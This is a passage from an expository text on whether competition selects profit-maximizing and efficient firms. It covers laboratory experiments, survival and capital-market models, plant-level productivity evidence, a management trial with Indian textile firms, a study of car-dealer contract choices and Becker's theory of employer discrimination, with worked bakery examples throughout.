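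But the competitive phase may not last. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had groups of two or three play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Customers spent a fixed total of 120, and each unit cost 10 to make. With two firms, the competitive output was 6 each and the Cournot output 3, while joint profit was highest at 0.1, the smallest output allowed. Players became highly competitive for about 50 rounds, as in the earlier experiments. Output then fell, often reaching the Cournot level after about 100 rounds, and kept falling until pairs of firms were producing almost as little as a cartel would.

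The players don't seem to have worked out their most profitable responses. Models fitted to individual choices suggest that players stopped copying the most profitable rival and began to match the others' average output. Players also kept changing output in the same direction as long as profit rose, and reversed when it fell. Matching punishes a firm that expands and rewards one that cuts back. In the bakery, two bakers who learned this could settle at 3 batches each and earn 18. A baker who maximized against a rival's 3 would make 4.5 and earn 20.25, but only until the rival matched her.

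Firms could not go out of business in any of these experiments, so the experiments test imitation and learning but not exit. It is also unclear how much time in a real trade one laboratory round represents. If a baker reconsiders her output once a month, the 50 competitive rounds correspond to about four years and the full 1,200 to a century. If she changes her prices every day, all 1,200 rounds correspond to little more than three years.

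## Survival when profits are uncertain and investors supply capital

Even a well-run firm may close after a series of bad years if its owner has kept too little cash in it. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, argued that an owner who maximizes profit always keeps too little cash in the firm for it to last forever.

### Why a profit maximizer eventually fails

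Suppose a bakery has 5 in cash. Each year its cash rises by 1 with probability 0.6 or falls by 1 with probability 0.4, and the bakery closes if the cash runs out. First suppose that the owner never takes anything out. Let x be the chance that the bakery's cash ever drops to 1 below today's level. Either it drops this year, or it rises and must later fall by 2, so

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solution that applies here is x = 2/3, the chance that a bakery's cash ever falls 1 below its current level. A bakery closes only if its cash falls 5 below its starting level, which has a probability of (2/3)^5, or about 13 per cent. The other 87 per cent last for ever, because their reserves grow and make ruin less and less likely.

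Now suppose the owner takes out everything above 5. The bakery is then never more than five bad years from closing. Five bad years in a row have a probability of only about 1 per cent, but they are certain to happen eventually. On average the bakery lasts about 74 years.

Dutta and Radner proved that a profit maximizer follows this kind of policy. They defined profit as the expected value of all the money that the owner and investors will ever withdraw, discounted at the market rate of interest. They used withdrawals rather than earnings because an owner who maximized discounted earnings would leave all the money in the firm, and the investors would never get a return.

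In the example, extra cash in the bakery is useful only as insurance against closing. That insurance is worth less the more cash the bakery already has, so the owner does best to withdraw nothing until cash reaches a certain limit, and then to withdraw any excess. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, had studied a similar trade-off between spending money now and avoiding bankruptcy later. Dutta and Radner also let owners choose among activities with different risks. When cash is nearly gone, the maximizer behaves as if she cared only about survival, and near the limit she picks the activity with the highest average earnings, however much they vary.

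If the baker can earn 6 per cent elsewhere, her best limit is 2. She takes out 3 of the 5 in the till at once, and her expected later withdrawals are worth 2.57 today, for a total of 5.57. With a limit of 5, the bakery would be worth only 4.30 to her, less than the 5 she would have if she emptied the till and closed. At lower interest rates, she keeps more in the till.

| Interest rate | Most cash she keeps | Average life, starting with that much cash |
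|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 | 9 years |
| 4% | 3 | 21 years |
| 2% | 6 | 126 years |
| 1% | 9 | 517 years |

All four bakeries are certain to fail eventually, but some will probably last longer than any study of the trade. The theorem therefore matters most for firms with low, erratic earnings whose owners could do well elsewhere.

An owner can make withdrawals and still have a chance of lasting for ever. Dutta and Radner's simplest case is a firm that pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. Its chance of never failing is

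1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where y is the starting cash and s is the variance of a year's earnings. The bakery earns 0.2 a year on average, with a variance of 0.96. If it starts with 5 and pays out 0.1 a year, the formula (which is approximate here, because it assumes that cash varies continuously) gives about a 65 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But a payment of 0.1 a year is worth at most 1.67 to investors who could earn 6 per cent elsewhere, so they would not put in 5 to get it.

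### Who would fund a firm that is built to last

One possible defence of Friedman's argument is that maximizers may eventually fail, but only they can raise money in the first place. Dutta and Radner replied that some firms can earn more than investors require, so their owners can use the difference as they like.

If investors put 2 into a new bakery with a maximizing owner, the withdrawals are worth 2.57. The investors need only 2 of that, or 78 per cent of each withdrawal, and the owner keeps the other 22 per cent. An owner who wants the bakery to last can leave her 22 per cent in the till instead. Her investors receive the same payments as the maximizer's until the day the maximizer's bakery would have closed. If there have been any withdrawals by then, the cash she left in the till keeps her bakery open. If she then pays out less than the bakery earns on average, it may last for ever.

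She can do this only because she has money left after paying the investors. If anyone could copy the best bakeries immediately and in unlimited numbers, owners would compete for funds until they had promised investors the full 2.57, and only maximizers could raise money. Dutta and Radner thought this unrealistic, since even a short delay in copying leaves the best firms with a surplus.

In the next version of the model, new firms arrive at regular intervals. Suppose 100 bakeries open each year. Ninety have maximizing owners and last about nine years on average. The other ten have owners who save, and five of those last forever. The number of bakeries with maximizing owners settles at about 790. The number of permanent savers rises by 5 a year, passes 790 after about 160 years, and reaches 5,000 after 1,000 years. Over time, the share of surviving bakeries that have maximizing owners falls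 toward zero.

This result is about the number of firms, not their size. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which owners who aim to survive come to outnumber the maximizers, although the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth. The example also assumes that the number of bakeries can grow without limit and without affecting the price of bread. Dutta and Radner had only preliminary results on competition for customers, which suggested that it guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of maximizers.

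A more basic objection is that investors should not let a bakery with good prospects close just because it runs out of cash. With 2 in new money it would again be worth 2.57, so a rescue would be profitable if the fees were less than 0.57. Dutta and Radner answered that a maximizer would need rescuing repeatedly, and that investors would eventually refuse if each rescue cost more than the last. If so, whether a maximizer is certain to fail depends on the cost of raising money as well as on the owner's policy. They also conceded that takeovers could restrain owners who save. A bakery with a lot of cash is attractive to a buyer who plans to withdraw it.

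### Oprea's experiment

Dutta and Radner's argument requires some owners to act in ways that favour survival over profit. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, found that many people do this even when they have nothing to gain from it.

Participants faced almost the same decision as the baker. Each had an account whose cash moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, slightly more often up than down. Before each round they set a limit on the cash in the account, and they received anything above it. If the cash ran out, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the round. Rounds ended at random times and participants lost any cash left in the account, which gave them a reason to withdraw early, much as interest does for the baker.

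The account started with 40, and the most profitable limit was 7 in both main versions of the game. In one version, an account run at that limit usually survived, and participants moved decisively towards it. In the other, such an account survived a round only 15 per cent of the time, and participants persistently kept too much cash in the account, which reduced their earnings.

Risk aversion does not explain this. Oprea points out in the paper's online *Supplement* (2014) that cash left in the account is at risk, so a risk-averse participant should withdraw sooner, and an extremely risk-averse one should withdraw everything at once. The typical participant could have earned more on average, with less variation, by lowering the limit.

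Experience didn't end the habit either. In one variant, 23 participants chose a single limit for four separate accounts over 50 rounds. This gave them four times as much feedback, and at the best limit at least one account would survive about 80 per cent of the time. The best limit was about 11, but by the final rounds the median participant chose 23, compared with 24.5 in a group of 11 people with one account each. Oprea found no significant difference between the groups, though they were small. In another variant, participants could change their limits during a round. They still responded to bankruptcy itself, even after Oprea controlled for how much they had withdrawn.

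The experiment had no investors and no competition, so it does not show that owners like these would take over a market. But it supports the assumption that firms differ in how much cash they keep. It also shows how selection could favour a mistake, because the participants who misjudged the game most were the least likely to go bankrupt.

### The survival index

Dutta and Radner assumed that extra money in the firm adds less and less to its earnings. In Nelson and Winter's model, retained earnings also pay for growth. Blume and Easley studied firms that grow this way and let each owner decide how much to reinvest. At first they assumed that returns are certain, owners foresee prices correctly, and nobody can borrow money or invest in anyone else's firm.

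How much an owner reinvests depends on her patience. Economists measure this with a discount factor, β, the weight she gives to satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. A baker with a β of 0.97 is more patient than one with a β of 0.94. Let R be what she gets back next year for each unit she reinvests, so that a return of 10 per cent means an R of 1.10. She has chosen well when she could not gain by moving a little spending from one year to the other, which means that

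u′(c now) = βR × u′(c next year)

where c is her spending and u′ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of it. The same condition holds for a rival. Dividing one condition by the other and repeating the step over T years gives, if returns stay constant,

u′(hers) / u′(rival's) = constant × (β₂R₂ / β₁R₁)^T

where 1 marks the baker and 2 her rival. Suppose β₁R₁ is larger. Then the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The baker's own u′ cannot fall to zero, because the economy's output is limited and so is her spending. The rival's u′ must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if the rival's spending falls towards nothing. Blume and Easley proved that the rival's share of capital vanishes too.

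The product βR is the survival index. If an owner has logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, she reinvests a share β of her wealth, so her capital is multiplied by βR every year. Owners with other utility functions may reinvest different shares, but who survives still depends on how their values of βR compare.

Suppose two bakers have this kind of utility. One earns 10 per cent and has a β of 0.94, while the other earns 8 per cent and has a β of 0.97. Their indexes are 1.034 and about 1.048, so the less profitable bakery doubles in size relative to the other about every 53 years.

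If the two bakers are equally patient, only returns matter. Blume and Easley showed that a maximizer then drives out a rival with the same technology who keeps making noticeably worse choices. This confirms Friedman's claim about which firms grow, but only among equally patient owners, and the argument gives no reason to expect maximizers to be more patient than other people. Blume and Easley also found that a firm survives, however badly its owner runs it, if it is the only maker of something customers always want. As its output shrinks, the price rises without limit, and the higher price allows the firm to recover.

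### Why the market may not settle

Blume and Easley next asked whether a market in which only profit maximizers survive behaves as the theory of maximizing firms predicts, which Koopmans had doubted. They found that it does if the market reaches a steady state, but that it may never reach one, because prices change as firms grow.

Suppose a town has one bread maker and one butter maker, who both maximize profit and are equally patient. Each unit of capital makes one unit of food. Customers eat the two together, so a glut of one cuts its price sharply. If there is 1.5 times as much bread as butter, bread sells for 1/1.5², or four ninths, of the price of butter. At the start, 60 of the town's 100 units of capital are in bread and 40 are in butter. If bread sells for 4 and butter for 9, the bread maker takes in 240 and the butter maker 360. Both reinvest the same share of what they take in,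 so the next year 60 per cent of the capital is in butter, and butter is the food in glut. The shares swap every year, and the town never reaches the even split at which both would earn the same return. The swings would die out if prices were less sensitive to quantities and would grow if they were more sensitive.

In Blume and Easley's example, each firm makes some of both goods, and the result depends in the same way on how strongly customers want the two together. As that preference gets stronger, the market stops settling into one state and alternates between two, then among four. Eventually it moves chaotically, with one firm's share of capital ranging from about 20 per cent to almost all of it.

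Their next example counts more strongly against the as-if claim. One firm makes mainly the first of two goods, and another makes mainly the second. These specialists compete with two firms that make a more even mix. Together the specialists could produce more of both goods from the same inputs than the mixed firms could. Yet when customers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, the mixed firms take over and the specialists disappear, probably because gains and losses compound. A specialist that loses half its capital one year and gains 60 per cent the next has 80 left out of 100, while a mixed firm that loses and then gains 10 per cent has 99. Even an efficient newcomer with a third of all the capital would lose that capital. But if the two specialists merged, they could move money between their activities and would drive the others out.

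Adaptation does not solve this problem, since the result holds even if all four firms already maximize profit with the capital they have. The market lacks a way to move capital to where it will be needed next year.

Compounding also matters when returns are random. Suppose a bakery gains 50 per cent or loses 30 per cent each year with equal odds. Its average return is 10 per cent, but a good year and a bad one together multiply its capital by 1.05, so in the long run it grows by only about 2.5 per cent a year. A bakery that earns a steady 8 per cent will almost certainly overtake it. Blume and Easley conjectured that selection under uncertainty favours firms with the highest long-run compound growth rather than those with the highest expected profit, but they did not prove it for firms.

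### What capital markets change

Investors who foresaw next year's prices could end the cycle in bread and butter by moving money out of whichever good was about to become too plentiful. Blume and Easley therefore added a market in which people can lend to one another and capital owners can invest in any firm. If everyone forecasts correctly, the economy reaches the competitive outcome.

If investors judge profit correctly, a firm that does not maximize profit never receives any money, provided that a maximizer with the same technology is available. It never opens, so there is nothing for selection to remove. Blume and Easley remark that "the market gets it right from the outset". The absence of such firms then follows from the assumption about investors rather than from selection.

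Selection matters again if some investors are mistaken, because a badly run firm can then open and will last as long as its backers have money. Blume and Easley added to their two-firm example a wasteful firm that uses the same method as the second firm but gets only 80 per cent of the output. One investor always expects the prices that would hold if everybody invested correctly. The other always puts 87.5 per cent of his money into the first firm and the rest into the wasteful one. If the better-informed investor starts with less than 99.94 per cent of the wealth, his long-run share stays between roughly 38 and 71 per cent, and the mistaken investor goes on funding the wasteful firm.

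The better-informed investor's forecasts are right only when everyone else's are. When others are wrong, he can put too little into the first firm, which raises its return and benefits the mistaken investor, who has most of his money there. This example shows only what can happen. The better-informed investor believes the two efficient firms are equally profitable, so he could divide his money between them in many ways, and Blume and Easley chose one that produces this result. They note that with other rules for dividing the money, the market reaches the competitive outcome from any starting point.

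In Blume and Easley's examples, where investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, an investor who forecasts perfectly, allowing for other people's errors, drives out anyone who backs only badly run firms. Blume and Easley thought it unreasonable to assume that real markets contain such an investor. In one example, a mistaken investor moves all his money from one firm to another every thirteenth period, and the perfect forecaster must know this and move his own money at the same time to offset it.

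### Which investors survive

When investors supply the capital, whether badly run firms survive depends on whether the investors who favour them do. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that people who forecast share prices better than average would grow richer, and that their growing influence on the market would bring prices closer to true values. In a survey of later work, Blume and Easley report that Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of this in 2000. In his model, if some investors have correct expectations and all are equally patient, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to any economy with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, provided that total output stays within bounds.

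For example, suppose a yearly harvest is good with probability 0.6. One investor knows this, while another thinks the odds are even. If both have logarithmic utility, each divides his savings between claims that pay after a good harvest and claims that pay after a bad one, in proportion to the probabilities he believes. A good harvest then multiplies the mistaken investor's wealth, relative to the other's, by 0.5/0.6, and a bad one multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. Over many harvests, the mistaken investor's relative wealth falls by about 2 per cent a year, halving about every 34 years.

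An investor with less accurate beliefs can make up for his losses by being more patient. If his discount factor is 0.97 and the other investor's is 0.94, he reinvests about 3 per cent more of his wealth each year, which outweighs the 2 per cent he loses on his bets. In complete markets the survival index therefore depends on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, but not on attitudes to risk. Norman later showed that under certain conditions, including logarithmic utility, investors' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which a type's share grows when it does better than the average.

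With incomplete markets, the result can fail even when everyone is equally patient. Suppose investors who are too optimistic about a company bid up its share price. Investors with accurate beliefs expect low returns from the shares, and if they have nothing better to buy, they may sensibly save less. The optimists keep saving and come to hold a growing share of the wealth. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that investors with correct beliefs can disappear in this way. The company may then keep its funding however poorly it performs, because the people who would have refused to invest in it have little money left.

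## Whether efficient firms displace inefficient ones in the data

Whether competition removes inefficient firms depends partly on how much firms differ, how long the differences last, and whether the better firms grow while the worse ones close. Economists can't answer these questions from theory alone, but since about 1990 they have been able to study them in records that government statisticians collect from individual plants. The records seldom show whether a firm chose its most profitable option, so most studies look instead at productivity, meaning how much a plant produces from given inputs.

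The usual measure, total factor productivity, allows for several inputs at once. A common formula is

A = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

where Y is output and K, L and M are capital, labour and materials. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. If two bakeries use the same ovens, hours and flour, and one makes 12 batches while the other makes 10, the first is 20 per cent more productive. Anything the records leave out also ends up in A, so a bakery with better-trained staff working the same hours will look more productive too.

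### The gap between the best and worst plants

Syverson (2010) reports in the survey *What Determines Productivity?* that, in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. These industries are narrow, and Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw blade manufacturing as an example. Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India.

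If the two American plants pay the same input prices, the less productive one spends nearly twice as much to make each unit. If competition were as intense as Enke assumed, that plant should have closed long ago, but a tenth of all plants are even less productive.

The true productivity gap between plants is probably wider than the measured one. White, Reiter and Petrin (2016), in *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion*, found that the Census Bureau had filled in at least one missing figure in 79 per cent of the plant records in the 2002 census of manufactures. The Bureau mostly used industry averages or simple regressions, which make plants look more alike than they are. When White and colleagues drew the missing figures from similar plants instead, productivity varied more in 90 per cent of industries. In the average industry, the ratio of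 productivity at the 75th percentile to productivity at the 25th rose by about 18 per cent.

Syverson shows with a simple model that a wide productivity gap is compatible with some selection. To illustrate, suppose a baker who hires L hours of labour makes A√L batches, so each extra hour adds less bread than the one before. An hour costs 1, rent and normal profit come to 9, and a batch sells for 6. A baker with an A of 1 does best with 9 hours. She makes 3 batches, takes in 18 and exactly covers her costs. A baker with an A of 2 does best with 36 hours, makes 12 batches and has 27 left over. She could make twice as much bread as the first baker from the same hours, but she doesn't expand to supply the whole town because one more hour would add less to her revenue than it costs.

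Newcomers in the model learn their A only after paying to enter. Suppose one in four has an A of 2 and the rest have an A of 1. At a price of 6, a baker with an A of 2 earns 27 and one with an A of 1 earns nothing, so a newcomer can expect to earn 6.75. If entry costs that much, nobody else has a reason to enter, the price stays at 6, and both kinds of baker remain. If entry costs only 2.8, newcomers arrive until the price falls to 4.5. A baker with an A of 1 would then lose about 4, so she closes or never opens.

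In this model, selection removes bakers whose productivity is below a minimum, and that minimum is higher where entry is cheaper. All the bakers maximize profit, including the less productive ones. A productivity gap is therefore evidence against the idea that competition quickly removes inefficient firms, but it is not evidence that managers choose badly. High productivity is not evidence that they choose well either, since a baker with an excellent recipe can still price her bread badly.

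### How quickly an advantage fades

For selection to work, the differences between firms must last. According to Syverson, studies find that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. This supports his conclusion that the differences are not fleeting, at least in the sense that they are not accidents of a single year.

Firms' advantages look much less durable when compared with the time that selection through growth requires. If 80 per cent of an advantage survives each year, a third of it is left after five years; if 60 per cent survives, only 8 per cent is left. A bakery earning 10 per cent a year doubles in size relative to a rival earning 8 per cent about every 38 years, but only if the 2-point gap lasts. If the gap shrinks by a fifth each year, the yearly gaps add up to only 10 points, so the stronger bakery gains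 only about 10 per cent on its rival in total.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because errors in the records make plants seem to change rank more than they do, and some plants may have a permanent advantage that yearly fluctuations obscure. But the calculation suggests why new gaps could open about as fast as selection closes old ones.

### Which plants close

Less productive plants are more likely to close. Syverson describes this as one of the most robust findings in the field, nearly the same across countries, periods and industries. It supports the last step in the selection argument, but the usual measure of productivity makes it hard to tell what surviving plants are good at.

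Most records show a plant's revenue but not the quantity it sold. Suppose two bakeries use the same inputs. One makes and sells 12 batches at 10 each, and the other makes and sells 10 batches at 12 each. Both take in 120, so they look equally productive, although the first is better at baking and the second has found customers who will pay more.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated physical efficiency from price by studying nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, cardboard boxes and ice. The American census recorded quantities as well as revenue for these products, so they could calculate each plant's physical productivity, its price, and how much customers wanted its product at a given price. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, while plants with high productivity measured by revenue tended to charge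 more.

Low physical productivity and low revenue productivity both predicted closure, as did a low price and weak demand. Neither measure is enough alone, because physical productivity ignores demand, and revenue productivity combines efficiency and demand without showing how much each contributes. Foster and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had understated the effects of both efficiency and demand on survival. Syverson adds that demand was extremely important for survival even among these plain products. The results held when White and colleagues repeated the analysis with a better treatment of missing data.

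The market selects for profitability. This fits Friedman's argument, which was about profit, but it weakens the inference from survival to good management. A profitable bakery may owe its customers to careful work or to the luck Alchian warned about, and plant records can't distinguish the two because they show only that customers came.

A survey by Bloom and Van Reenen, which Syverson describes, comes closer to measuring skill. Interviewers telephoned plant managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored the firms on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and promoted staff. The managers did not know their answers were being scored. When a second interviewer scored the same firm, the two scores had a correlation of 0.73, so they seem to measure something real. Firms with higher scores were more productive, earned a higher return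 on capital and were more likely to survive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of scores was associated with a productivity gain of between 3.2 and 7.5 per cent, which is at most a quarter of the gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity.

In the survey, management scores were also lower where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed to the founder's eldest son. An heir who keeps a poorly run firm open accepts a lower return than someone else could earn from it.

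### Whether better firms grow faster

A firm can also lose market share without closing, if its rivals grow faster. Nelson and Winter's models depend heavily on this process, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on closure.

In *Testing the Principle of 'Growth of the Fitter'* (2007), Alex Coad found that more profitable French manufacturers grew faster afterwards, but the effect was so small that profit was nearly useless for predicting growth. In *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010), Bottazzi and colleagues also found only a weak link between how efficient or profitable French and Italian manufacturers were and how fast they grew.

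*Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (Dosi and colleagues, 2015) reports that in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, recent changes in a firm's productivity explained more of its growth than its level of productivity did. A firm that went from bad to mediocre tended to grow, while one that had been excellent for years had less of an advantage. The selection argument depends on the level, because an industry moves towards its best methods only if the firms that already use them gain market share. Together, the level and recent changes left most of the variation in growth unexplained.

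The weak link between profits and growth may be partly due to owners who take profits out or can't repeat their success in a second shop. A year is also a short time to measure growth over. Firms expand in steps, so if a firm prospers for six years and then builds a second factory, its profits will seem to have no effect on its growth in most years.

In the United States, the link between a business's productivity and its growth has weakened. Jobs move between businesses more slowly than they did in the 1980s, and Decker and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that businesses had become less responsive to sudden changes in their productivity. A business whose productivity rises now adds fewer workers than it once would have, and one whose productivity falls sheds fewer. The changes in productivity had themselves become more varied, so the slowdown can't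 be explained by businesses becoming more alike or having fewer such changes. The paper also found some signs that the weaker response has slowed productivity growth in the economy as a whole.

The movement of business between firms still matters. Syverson cites work by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan in which this movement, including the opening and closing of plants, accounts for a substantial part of productivity growth. A small tendency for business to move to more productive plants can add up across thousands of them, even if it does little to predict what happens to any one plant.

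### Replacement and improvement

An industry's average productivity can rise because inefficient firms exit or because firms adapt, and American retailing is a clear case of exit. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all of its productivity growth came from less efficient single-store firms closing and national chains opening branches. The single-store firms could not easily copy what made the chains efficient, which presumably included their size.

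Iron-ore mines in northern Minnesota survived new competition by becoming more productive, in a case that Syverson takes from a study by Schmitz. High transport costs had long protected them from foreign competitors, but around 1980 Brazilian ore became as cheap as theirs in the Great Lakes region. The mines had produced about two tons per hour of labour for several decades, and by 1985 they produced four. Most of the gain came from loosening work rules that had limited the tasks a manager could give each worker.

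The mines, like Lester's companies, may have been forgoing profit until the pressure came, but a model by Holmes, Levine and Schmitz gives another explanation. Improvements often disrupt production at first, and a firm loses more from the disruption when it earns more on each sale. Suppose a new oven will save a baker 50, but she will lose the sale of 20 batches while the builders install it. If she makes a profit of 4 on each batch, she loses 80 and is right to keep the old oven. If a rival opens and her profit falls to 1 a batch, she loses only 20 and should buy the new one. Competition makes her more efficient even though she was maximizing profit all along.

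Economists disagree about why ready-mixed concrete plants are more productive in competitive markets. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete only with others nearby. Syverson found that where there is more construction, and therefore more plants close together, the least productive plants are more productive than those elsewhere, average productivity is higher, and productivity varies less between plants. He interpreted this as selection, because customers in a crowded market can easily leave a plant with high costs. In 2020, Matthew Backus attributed the higher productivity to improvement within firms instead.

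A wide productivity gap between firms can indicate strong or weak selection, depending on why the gap is there. In the concrete markets Syverson studied, productivity varies less among firms where selection is stronger. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024), which uses business-survey data for 1997–2021, instead treats a larger gap between the average firm and a firm near the bottom as a sign of stronger selection. It finds larger gaps and fewer firms in sectors with higher returns to scale, where output rises more when a firm increases all its inputs together. It also concludes that mark-ups of price over cost weaken selection, as one would expect if they let inefficient firms cover their costs.

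### An experiment with Indian textile firms

Surveys can't show whether good management makes firms productive or successful firms can afford good managers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this on 17 large textile firms near Mumbai in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They randomly chose plants to receive several months of free consulting to introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. The other plants received only a short diagnosis.

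The plants with full help raised their productivity by 17 per cent in the first year by wasting less cloth and holding less stock, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. The practices were neither secret nor new. The owners had been forgoing a large profit, and the researchers concluded that this was mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of a practice, and others did not believe it would pay.

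Badly run firms had survived because well-run ones did not expand at their expense. Owners were reluctant to give senior posts to people outside the family because they did not trust them with the firm's money. A firm could therefore grow only as large as the owner's relatives could supervise, and the number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. The third link of the selection argument was missing because profit did not determine which firms grew.

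The sample is small, and these were family firms in a country where owners had good reason to doubt that courts would help them against a dishonest manager. But the trial shows that firms with hundreds of workers can go on for years making choices clearly worse than others available to them.

### American car dealers and their bonus contracts

All of this evidence measures the quality of a firm's decisions indirectly, from its results. In *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026) studied a decision for which they could calculate the most profitable choice. They had records from 4,170 American dealerships that sold one large manufacturer's cars between 2017 and 2019. Each year the manufacturer offered dealers two bonus contracts, one with high bonuses for a $40,000 fee and one with lower bonuses for $20,000. Dealers could also decline both.

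The bonus on each car depended on how the month's sales compared with sales in the same month a year earlier. In 2017, a dealer who sold between 106 and 120 per cent of the earlier number received 500 dollars a car under the expensive contract and 350 under the cheap one. A dealer who sold 55 cars in such a month gained 8,250 dollars from having the expensive contract, so three such months more than repaid the extra fee. A dealer who sold 11 cars gained 1,650 dollars, and would not quite have recovered the fee even by reaching that range every month.

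In 2018 and 2019 the choice was simpler, because the expensive contract doubled both the bonuses and the fee. Any dealer who made money on the cheap contract would have made twice as much on the expensive one, and any dealer who lost money on the cheap one should have declined both. The cheap contract made sense only for a dealer willing to give up some expected profit to limit a possible loss.

For the 2,482 dealerships that had joined the scheme at least once, Huffman and colleagues used actual sales to calculate what the other options would have paid. Dealers had made the wrong choice in 20 per cent of cases, at an average cost of 18,453 dollars a year. The most common mistake was choosing the cheap contract when the expensive one would have paid more.

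This method uses outcomes to judge decisions, which Alchian thought unfair to anyone who has to decide in advance. A dealer who took the cheap contract and then had an unexpectedly good year counts as mistaken. The researchers therefore asked what the dealers must have expected for their choices to make sense. The typical dealer who lost between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars by choosing the cheap contract would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27 per cent, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Bad luck or caution may explain some of the smaller mistakes, but the large ones are difficult to explain that way.

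Dealers chose better where they had more competition. One measure of competition was the share of sales in a local television market that went to the largest of a dealer's rivals. Dealers picked the wrong contract 11.6 per cent of the time where that share was about 4 per cent, and 22.9 per cent of the time where it was about 72 per cent. The sales records come from one manufacturer, so these shares seem to leave out competition from other makes, which probably matters a good deal to car buyers.

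Competitive places might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also followed individual dealers as their local markets changed. These estimates imply that moving from perfect competition to monopoly would raise the rate of mistakes by 15 to 25 percentage points. The results were clear for two of the four measures of competition and less certain for the other two (p = 0.10 and p = 0.13). The estimates also extrapolate a long way, since few markets can have changed that much in three years.

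The improvement came from dealers who stayed in business and chose better, which is adaptation, rather than from competition closing badly run dealerships. If closures had been responsible, the link between competition and good choices should have weakened when the 461 dealerships that closed during the period were left out. It was almost unchanged: the main estimate for individual dealers, using the largest rival's share, went from 0.176 to 0.184. Dealers in competitive markets were also not noticeably more likely to close.

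This is good evidence about these three years, but weaker evidence about selection over longer periods. Huffman and colleagues acknowledge that exit might be expected to matter little in so short a time. They also acknowledge that looking only at survivors probably overstates how much firms in general improve, because the firms that left may be those that could not improve. The tests also don't compare closure rates between dealers who chose well and those who chose badly. Dealerships that opened during the period made mistakes 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for established ones. Established dealers may have learned from experience, or earlier competition may already have removed the worst of them.

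The researchers think the mistakes most likely come from inattention, and that managers check their figures more carefully when they face a strong rival. They can't rule out other reasons, such as optimism, a dislike of losses or pressure from the manufacturer to take the expensive contract. Even in the most competitive quarter of the sample, dealers chose wrongly 17 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 18,231 dollars. Dealers in the scheme earned an average of about 262,000 dollars a year from their contracts, so the typical mistake cost roughly 7 per cent of that, or somewhat more if the mistaken dealers were smaller than the rest. A dealership can bear such a loss for many years, and could presumably bear it just as long if the owner were giving up the money on purpose.

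## Whether firms with goals other than profit are driven out

Some owners give up profit on purpose. Prejudice in hiring is a useful case to study because researchers can see whom a firm employs and check whether firms that pass over cheaper workers close sooner or grow more slowly than others. In 1953, Friedman guessed that employers could indulge such prejudice only where competition was weak.

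### What prejudice costs an employer

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Becker supposed that an employer may have a "taste for discrimination", meaning that he would give up some income to avoid employing members of a certain group. If women earn a wage w, an employer with such a taste against women acts as if a woman cost w + d, where d is the amount he would pay to avoid employing her.

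Suppose a bakery needs four workers. Men and women do the work equally well, but a man costs 11 a year and a woman 10. A baker who is prejudiced against women acts as if each woman cost more than her wage. If he adds 0.5 to her wage in his mind, he still hires four women and earns as much as an unprejudiced baker. If he adds 3, he hires four men and pays 44 instead of 40. He would also pay 44 if he added 30, because once a prejudice is strong enough to change whom he hires, its cost depends only on the wage gap and the number of workers.

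Suppose a bakery staffed by women makes a profit of 10, while a prejudiced baker who won't hire women makes 6, which is his normal profit. Newcomers who hire women can earn more than that, so they enter and push the price down until bakeries like theirs make only 6. The prejudiced baker then makes 2, which is below his normal profit. In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that in the long run only "the least discriminatory firms survive" (quoted in Pager 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*).

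This was awkward for Becker's theory because discrimination had lasted. *Race Discrimination*, a 2020 review of the economic research, still reports substantial evidence of it. Many economists therefore looked for things that might protect prejudiced employers from competition, such as the time workers need to find another job or the cost of replacing staff. According to *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998), others argued that competition would have eliminated discrimination by now, so the remaining gap between men's and women's pay must reflect differences in productivity. This argument assumes that the market-selection hypothesis is true and uses it to dismiss evidence against it.

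Hellerstein and colleagues complain that people who argue that competition drives out prejudiced employers overlook Becker's conditions. Under perfect competition, there must be enough unprejudiced potential employers. If competition is imperfect but new firms can enter, one unprejudiced employer is enough, provided it can grow without becoming less efficient. The bakeries in this example could not, since each additional batch costs more than the last. If no new firms can enter, an unprejudiced buyer may still take over the prejudiced firm.

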